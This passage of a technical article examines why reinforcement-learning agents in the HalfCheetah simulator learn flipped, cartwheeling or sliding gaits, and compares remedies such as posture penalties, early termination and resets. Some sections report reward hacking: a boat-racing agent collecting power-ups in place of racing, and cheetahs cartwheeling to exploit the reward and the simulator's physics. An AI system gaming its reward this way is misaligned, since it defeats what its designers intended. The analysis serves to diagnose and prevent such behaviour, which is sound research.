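RSPO's score is 11 times as high as that of the restarts, but its policies weren't 11 times as different. Suppose that all five policies in a group are equally similar to one another, with similarity k. The determinant is then

(1 − k)⁴ × (1 + 4k)

A score of 0.033 corresponds to a k of about 0.69, and a score of 0.359 to a k of about 0.39. The restarts would be more alike than the RSPO policies, but far from identical.

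A single pair of similar policies can also produce a low score. If two of the five policies have a similarity of 0.983, and the other three are completely different from them and from each other, the determinant is again about 0.033, even though the group contains four gaits. This is a serious weakness for counting gaits. If the cheetah had only three common gaits, any five runs would include at least one repeat, and the score could be low even if seeds chose between the three at random.

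The Vendi score, which Hedayatian and Nikolaidis use, handles repeats better. It estimates the effective number of different policies in a group from the eigenvalues λᵢ of the similarity table, scaled to add up to 1:

Vendi score = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The measure gives about 2.4 for the first example, where all five policies are moderately similar, and about 3.9 for the second, which has four distinct policies and a near copy of one of them. The determinant is the same for both groups.

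Zhou and colleagues also looked at the policies and report that the methods they compared with RSPO "often converge to very similar behaviors" on HalfCheetah and Hopper. This makes the second example less likely, but the remark covers all of those methods together, and they give no count for the restarts.

The score can also be misleading in the other direction. On one map of the video game StarCraft II, restarts that looked identical to a human scored 0.981 out of 1. Small changes in the timing of actions were enough to raise the score. Zhou and colleagues concluded that watching the policies was still the best way to tell strategies apart.

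### The cheetah gaits that RSPO found

Pictures in the paper's appendix show three HalfCheetah gaits, which Zhou and colleagues label normal running, handstand running and upside-down running. The upside-down gait is another example of a cheetah moving forward while flipped, this time under an algorithm built on PPO.

The five policies in each series earned these average returns:

| Policy | Return | Standard deviation | Return per step |
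|---|---|---|---|
| First (ordinary PPO) | 2,343 | 882 | 4.6 |
| Second | 1,790 | 950 | 3.5 |
| Third | 1,710 | 1,394 | 3.3 |
| Fourth | 859 | 498 | 1.7 |
| Fifth | 1,194 | 640 | 2.3 |

The captions don't match the gaits to these policies, so the upside-down runner's return is unknown. The upside-down runner is probably one of the later policies, since the first had no reason to avoid normal running, but an ordinary PPO agent could also have flipped in one of the three repetitions. The third policy's standard deviation is nearly as large as its average return, which would make sense if it learned a different gait in each repetition.

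The ordinary reward also might not sustain all these gaits. Zhou and colleagues describe them as local optima, but they acknowledge that a policy can end up at the edge of what the novelty rule allows. Such a policy would get more reward by becoming slightly more like an earlier one, and only the rule prevents it. A researcher could test this by switching off the rule and continuing to train the upside-down runner with ordinary PPO. If it stayed upside down, the gait would be stable without the rule.

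The low returns limit what the restarts can show about longer training. Episodes lasted 512 steps instead of 1,000, and the policy network had one hidden layer of 64 units. Zhou and colleagues thought both might have reduced the scores. Even per step, the first policy earned less than half as much reward as Yasui and colleagues' runner. Agents whose gaits look alike at this speed might develop different strides as they get faster, or a few might stay stuck in a gait that others would abandon.

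The sample is also small, at 15 runs (five restarts in each of three repetitions). Even if all 15 cheetahs had run the same way, another gait could still turn up in as many as 18 per cent of runs, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The study is therefore evidence against every seed producing a new gait, but it can't rule out that a cheetah occasionally learns to run on its back.

Similar gaits across restarts are also consistent with lock-in, since early experience could push nearly every run towards the same gait if the algorithm explores in the same way each time. Plappert and colleagues described flipping as the usual result of three of their DDPG settings. The choice of algorithm may therefore affect the gait more than the seed does.

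### Gaits that researchers asked for

Researchers can get a much wider range of movements from the cheetah by changing the objective, as they did to produce triple backflips or encourage crawling. These movements aren't evidence of what a new seed would produce under the normal reward.

AutoQD keeps the normal reward but adds a search for variety. It is a quality-diversity algorithm, meaning that it sorts policies into grid cells by behavior and tries to find the highest-scoring policy for each cell. Most such algorithms need a person to choose the grid's axes, such as foot contacts, but AutoQD computes four axes from the states and actions of the policies it has found so far.

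On HalfCheetah, many of AutoQD's policies slid forward slowly, close to the ground, with small, rapid leg movements. The average return across AutoQD's collection was 903, compared with 2,526 for a similar search that used foot contacts. AutoQD's Vendi score, which measures variety, was higher, at 5.3 effective policies against 3.4, but with three seeds each the difference could be due to chance.

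Hedayatian and Nikolaidis think sliding took over because it is stable and easy to find early. AutoQD recalculates its axes from the policies already in the collection, giving more weight to those with higher returns. Once sliding policies fill the collection, the axes mostly describe different ways of sliding, and AutoQD searches for more of them. This resembles lock-in within a single run, except that the early gait shapes a search designed to find variety across thousands of policies.

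Hedayatian and Nikolaidis watched ten policies from the best fifth of the collection, chosen to be as far apart as possible on AutoQD's axes. The cheetahs differed mainly in how fast and how often they moved their joints, and less in posture. Of the two the paper illustrates, one takes large steps on the tip of its front leg, and the other tilts its head down so that much of the front leg touches the ground.

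## Flawed reward or failed search, and the remedies for each

If a HalfCheetah agent learns to run on its back, one of two things has gone wrong. Either the designer wanted upright running but didn't include it in the reward, or upright running earns more reward but training failed to find it. The two problems need different remedies. Better exploration helps with the second but can make the first worse.

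Irpan holds the second view and reserves the term "reward hacking" for a clever solution that earns more reward than the one the designer had in mind. The post's example is a boat-racing game from OpenAI that gives points for hitting checkpoints and picking up power-ups, so an agent can earn more by collecting power-ups than by finishing the race. The flipped cheetah comes later, in a part about local optima that are hard to escape even when the reward is good. Irpan writes there that "reward hacking is the exception" and that, more often, an agent ends up with a poor solution because it explored too little or too much.

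The reward still plays a part in this account. Earlier in the post, Irpan uses HalfCheetah as an example of a shaped reward, which gives credit for partial progress as well as for the finished skill, and warns that shaped rewards can bias learning. Rewarding all forward movement makes the task much easier to learn, but it also rewards the cheetah for its first fall.

### The deciding test

To tell the two faults apart, compare the best that each posture can earn under the same reward. Let J(π) be the average return of policy π, and define

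J_up = the highest J(π) of any policy that runs upright

J_flip = the highest J(π) of any policy that travels flipped

If J_flip is higher, flipping is the better solution under the current reward, and the designer needs a different reward. If J_up is higher, a run that ends up flipped has failed because its search missed a better solution.

The reward and the search can both be at fault. The designer left a posture term out of HalfCheetah's reward. But if running on the feet is fastest, the best policy is upright anyway, and the omission does no harm as long as training finds that policy.

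The few known scores support Irpan. The PPO agent that walked on its head returned about 1,700, while Yasui and colleagues' upright runner returned about 9,668 under the same formula, so the head-walker failed to find a higher-scoring gait.

It doesn't show that every flipped gait is slow, because nobody was trying to make that one fast. A fairer comparison would train two groups of agents with the same algorithm, seeds and number of steps, then score the best policy from each group with the standard reward. One group would start on its feet, and its episodes would end if the cheetah tipped over. The other would start on its back, and its episodes would end if the cheetah got up. Nobody seems to have published this experiment.

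Some cases can't be classified as flawed reward or failed search because the relevant scores are missing. *Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* reports that the cheetah turned over at high speed, and that discouraging this in the reward enabled the planner to solve the task. The paper doesn't compare flipped and upright returns under the original reward, so flipping could have either lowered the return or raised it.

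### Tumbling that earns more than running

Cartwheeling, by contrast, outscored running in Zhang and colleagues' study. The five best cartwheeling agents averaged about 50,000, while agents that learned a fast run scored about 10,000. By the test above, the reward is therefore at fault.

In a blog post about the same work, *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) show two animations, one of the expected run and one of what their tuned agent did. They explain that the agent learned to turn a stumble into a cartwheel and then chained cartwheels together until the simulator failed. A sample simulator warning in the post reports an unstable acceleration in the robot's first degree of freedom at 40.42 seconds. That degree of freedom is horizontal movement, so the forward motion broke the simulation, almost ten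 seconds before the episode was due to end.

The extreme speeds didn't depend on the tuning method's copying of successful agents, which could have spread one lucky discovery. Zhang and colleagues also trained new agents with the best settings from each method, using five seeds, and some of these evaluations ran into the overflow too. The schedules from population-based training, which had produced the 50,000, did worse in this check than fixed settings found by simpler searches.

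The stored data mattered too. In the experiment that had produced the highest scores, performance fell by 75 per cent when the researchers copied an agent's networks but not its past experience. A new gait may be hard to keep without the data from which the model learned how that gait works.

A planner can reach similar speeds without a learned model. In *MBRL-Lib* (2021), Pineda, Amos and colleagues let a planner test its command sequences on the real HalfCheetah simulator. The planner collected 20,215.78 points in 679 steps before the simulation crashed with an overflow. That works out at more than a kilometre in 34 seconds, or about 30 metres per second. The planner had no model errors to exploit, so the simulator itself must allow these speeds. The paper doesn't describe the gait, so this isn't a second confirmed case of cartwheeling.

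These crashes suggest that the simulated physics is a third possible fault. MuJoCo advances the robot in short time steps, and its errors can grow when a body moves very fast. A researcher could test this by shortening the steps and training the agents again. If the cartwheels became slower than running, simulation errors would explain their advantage, and an upright gait might earn the most reward under accurate physics. If they stayed faster, the reward would need a posture term even in a perfect simulator.

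Lying on the back is still not a good solution, but better search alone might not produce upright running. An agent that explores well enough to get off its back might go on to discover cartwheels, and a designer who wants it to run upright would then have to change the reward.

### Penalties for pitch and height

The most direct change is to charge the agent for bad posture. *FlowOpt Policy* gives its planner this cost to minimise at each step:

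cost = −v + 5 × h(z) + 3θ² + 0.1 × ‖a‖²

The first and last terms are the standard reward with the signs reversed. θ is the torso's pitch in radians, and z is its height. The function h(z) is zero unless z drops below −0.3 metres. On the standard robot z starts near 0, so the torso can sink about 30 centimetres before the height term applies. This term is meant to cover postures that the pitch term misses, such as sliding on the belly with the body level.

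The pitch term is small for a normal runner and very large for a flipped one:

| Pitch reading (radians) | Posture | Pitch cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | Leaning by 15 degrees | 0.2 |
| 1.05 | Leaning by 60 degrees | 3.3 |
| 1.57 | Standing on end | 7.4 |
| 3.14 | On its back | 29.6 |
| 6.28 | On its feet after a full somersault | 118.4 |

A cheetah on its back would have to travel at about 30 metres per second to offset the penalty. At 2 metres per second it would lose about 28 points a step, while one standing still on its feet would lose nothing. The penalty therefore works whether the reward was flawed or the search failed. It lowers the value of a flipped gait where that was the best option, and it removes the small early gains that can lead a poor search to one.

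The last row of the table shows a problem with squaring the raw pitch reading, because the reading doesn't reset after a full turn. A cheetah that has somersaulted once and landed on its feet would lose 118 points every step until it rotated back the other way. A penalty of k × (1 − cos θ) avoids this, because it is zero whenever the cheetah is upright and 2k when it is on its back.

The right k depends on what the designer wants to prevent. Any k above about 1 would cancel the gains of a flipped cheetah that earns 1.7 points a step. But the penalty averages only k per step over a full turn, so k would have to be above about 40 to make a steady cartwheel at 50 metres per second earn less than a run at 10.

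A penalty that large also discourages useful recoveries. Suppose a fast runner trips, rolls over once in a second and keeps running. With k at 40, it loses about 800 points for the roll, as much as it earns in four seconds at full speed. The agent may learn to run more slowly so that it never trips. Irpan says researchers can keep adding terms and adjusting their weights until the right behaviour appears, but calls it "a very unfulfilling fight".

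Changing the reward also makes scores incomparable with those in other papers. The returns in *FlowOpt Policy*, for instance, are on their own scale. The solution is to train with the penalty but also calculate the standard return from the same test episodes.

Readers can sometimes estimate a penalty's effect from the reported figures. Lonelyguyse1, whose agent trained with an anti-flip penalty, reports an average speed of 7.465 metres per second and an average reward of 7.032 per step. The anti-flip penalty therefore reduced the reward by at most 0.433 per step in that test, and possibly by nothing, because the ordinary penalty for effort can be as high as 0.6 per step and could account for the whole difference.

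### Ending the episode after a fall

Early termination prevents the agent from earning reward on its back and needs only a limit on pitch or height. But it can teach an agent to fall on purpose. Early in training, a cheetah acting on random commands loses about 0.2 points a step. It loses about 200 points if it lasts the whole episode, but only about 4 if it falls over in the first second. Until the agent learns to use less torque or move forward, the quickest way to improve its score is to fall. The agent in Irpan's second-hand story about leaving a room had the same incentive.

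The usual fix is a survival bonus, which creates the opposite problem. With a bonus of 1 point a step, a cheetah that stands still for the whole episode earns 1,000 points. A cheetah that lurches forward at 2 metres per second with moderate effort might earn 2.7 points a step including the bonus, but it would have to stay up for 371 steps, or more than 18 seconds, to beat the one that stands still.

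Discounting makes this less of an obstacle for some algorithms. With γ at 0.99, standing still indefinitely is worth 100 points, and the lurching cheetah passes that after 47 steps. Discounting doesn't help random search, which compares the returns of whole episodes. On Humanoid, random search kept finding policies that collected the bonus by standing still.

Termination also makes returns more erratic, because one stumble can end an episode early. Mania and colleagues found that once a Humanoid policy was earning high rewards, small changes to its weights could make the robot fall early, so the returns varied widely. Without a correction for this, their algorithm's updates at iteration 300 would have been about a thousand times as large as at the start.

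*Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023) gave Ant, a four-legged robot that moves in three dimensions, a grace period so that it could recover from falls. The episode ends only when the robot has been upside down for a full second, where "upside down" means a torso angle of more than 2.7 radians (about 155 degrees). The paper used no termination rule for HalfCheetah.

A similar rule would suit a cheetah that rolls back onto its feet, but it wouldn't stop cartwheels. Cheetahs have managed three backflips in five seconds, and at that rate the body would be past 155 degrees for only about a quarter of a second per flip.

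Planners can also reject bad plans before carrying them out. In *GPU-Accelerated Continuous-Time Successive Convexification for Contact-Implicit Legged Locomotion*, Buckner and Elango (2026) used a planner that simulates many possible command sequences and discards any in which the torso tips past a critical pitch or sinks below a critical height. Because this is a strict limit, the researcher doesn't have to choose a penalty for falling. It also rules out any plan that passes through a forbidden posture, even if the cheetah would have landed back on its feet.

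### Giving the search better starting points

If upright running already earns more, the designer can leave the reward alone and help the agent find that gait. Parameter noise helps by making the agent try consistent changes in behaviour. Other remedies change where the agent starts or what it does after something goes wrong.

An agent that flips in the first second of every episode collects almost no data about running. Starting some episodes in mid-stride, with poses and speeds recorded from an upright runner, would give its critic data on the value of running. Starting others with the cheetah on its back or off balance would let it practise getting up. *FlowOpt Policy* tests its planner from off-balance starts, and *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* samples HalfCheetah's initial state at random. Neither paper tests whether varied starts prevent flipped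 gaits.

Turning up Gymnasium's starting noise is a poor way to do this. The same setting applies to every position, so enough noise to tilt the body by a quarter turn could also move the torso up or down by more than a metre and a half. The torso starts about 0.7 metres above the ground, so some cheetahs would start below the floor. The researcher needs to set pitch and height separately. Testing should still use the standard start, or the finished policy's score won't be comparable.

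Another option is to train again with a new seed. If a quarter of runs flip, the chance that three in a row do so is less than 2 per cent. If 90 per cent flip, it takes 22 runs to have a 90 per cent chance of getting at least one that doesn't. Restarts therefore help little when most runs flip, as they did for Plappert and colleagues' DDPG agents without parameter noise. They also multiply the computation needed, and a paper that reports only the successful run makes the algorithm look more reliable than it is.

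Restoring an earlier checkpoint after a sharp drop in performance takes fewer resources, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiments it kept cheetahs running instead of cartwheeling. It would probably not help a cheetah that already runs on its back, because learning to stand up would lower its reward for a while, and that drop could cause the program to restore the upside-down policy.

A researcher can also work out an upright gait in advance. Buckner and Elango calculated a trajectory for the cheetah and had their planner follow it for 3.2 seconds. Compared with the planner alone, this improved the score on the standard objective by 6.64 per cent and cut the torque cost by 10.52 per cent. The comparison slightly favours the calculated gait, because the planner alone was also optimising for an extra reward for alternating its feet. Supplying the gait also means the agent doesn't discover one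 for itself.

### An agent that asks to be put back on its feet

*When to Ask for Help* (2022) combines resets with a change to the reward. The agent has to learn to recognise the states that the researchers call irreversible, with the body tipped past 2π/3 radians (120 degrees), and request a reset rather than receive one on a fixed schedule.

The researchers train a classifier, a second network that estimates whether the cheetah can still recover. When the estimate falls below 0.5, the agent takes random actions for a while to gather more examples of being stuck, then asks for a reset. A supervisor puts the cheetah upright and labels the states it has passed through since the last reset.

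The supervisor only has to label a few states in each attempt. If a cheetah can never recover from an irreversible state, each attempt consists of a reversible part followed by an irreversible part, so the program can find the boundary by binary search. The supervisor labels the middle state, the program discards the half that can't contain the boundary, and they repeat this with the remaining half. An attempt of 2,000 steps needs about 11 labels.

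The labels also change what the critic learns. When an action leads to an irreversible state, its target value becomes

(R_min − ε) / (1 − γ)

where R_min is the lowest possible reward and ε is an optional extra penalty. This is the value of receiving the worst reward forever. In the cheetah task, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0, so the target is 0. However well the cheetah moves on its back, the agent learns to treat that posture as worthless.

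Over five seeds, the agent that asked for help reached its final performance after about 750 resets, using 8,748 labels on average. A comparison method that reset the cheetah as soon as it flipped needed about the same number of resets, but used a label for each of 3 million steps. An ordinary agent, with a reset every 2,000 steps and no special treatment of flipped states, learned much less per reset.

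The labelling method could mislabel part of an attempt on this robot, because it searches for a single boundary between reversible and irreversible states. A cheetah that somersaults passes 120 degrees and then lands on its feet, so a state labelled irreversible can come before a reversible one. The agent also gets little practice at standing up, because resets put it back on its feet. Resets take almost no effort in simulation, but 750 of them would be a lot of work with a real robot.

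The standard HalfCheetah task already puts the robot back on its feet every 1,000 steps, and some agents flip again, so resets alone don't reliably fix the problem. They help more when they come soon after the flip, before the replay buffer fills with data collected while the cheetah is on its back, or when the agent also has an incentive to avoid flipping.

### A simple check for flipped gaits

All these remedies depend on someone noticing the gait. With the default settings, pitch is the second of the 17 numbers the agent receives, so recording it takes little extra code. For each seed, the researcher should run at least one test episode without exploration noise and save cos θ at every step, the number of full turns, the lowest torso height, and the standard return, even if training used a different reward. The first three are enough to tell flipped, cartwheeling and sliding gaits apart.

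The largest angle alone is less useful because a single stumble can make it large, though a small maximum rules out flipping. Lonelyguyse1 also recorded a lowest torso height of 0.534 metres, which rules out a long belly slide as well as a flipped gait in that episode.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment* labels HalfCheetah data in more detail than this, sorting recorded movements by speed, torso angle, torso height and the height of each foot. The same measurements would work for comparing seeds.

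Someone should also watch a video from every seed, as Henderson and colleagues' advice on showing behaviour implies. Ten full episodes take eight minutes and 20 seconds to watch. Videos show gaits that the measurements miss, such as hopping on one leg with the body level.

Repeating the check at several points in training shows when the cheetah first turned over and whether it ever ran upright before that. Comparing gaits with returns then helps identify the problem. If flipped runs score below upright ones from the same batch, the search needs to be improved. If tumbling cheetahs score highest, the reward or the simulator needs to change.
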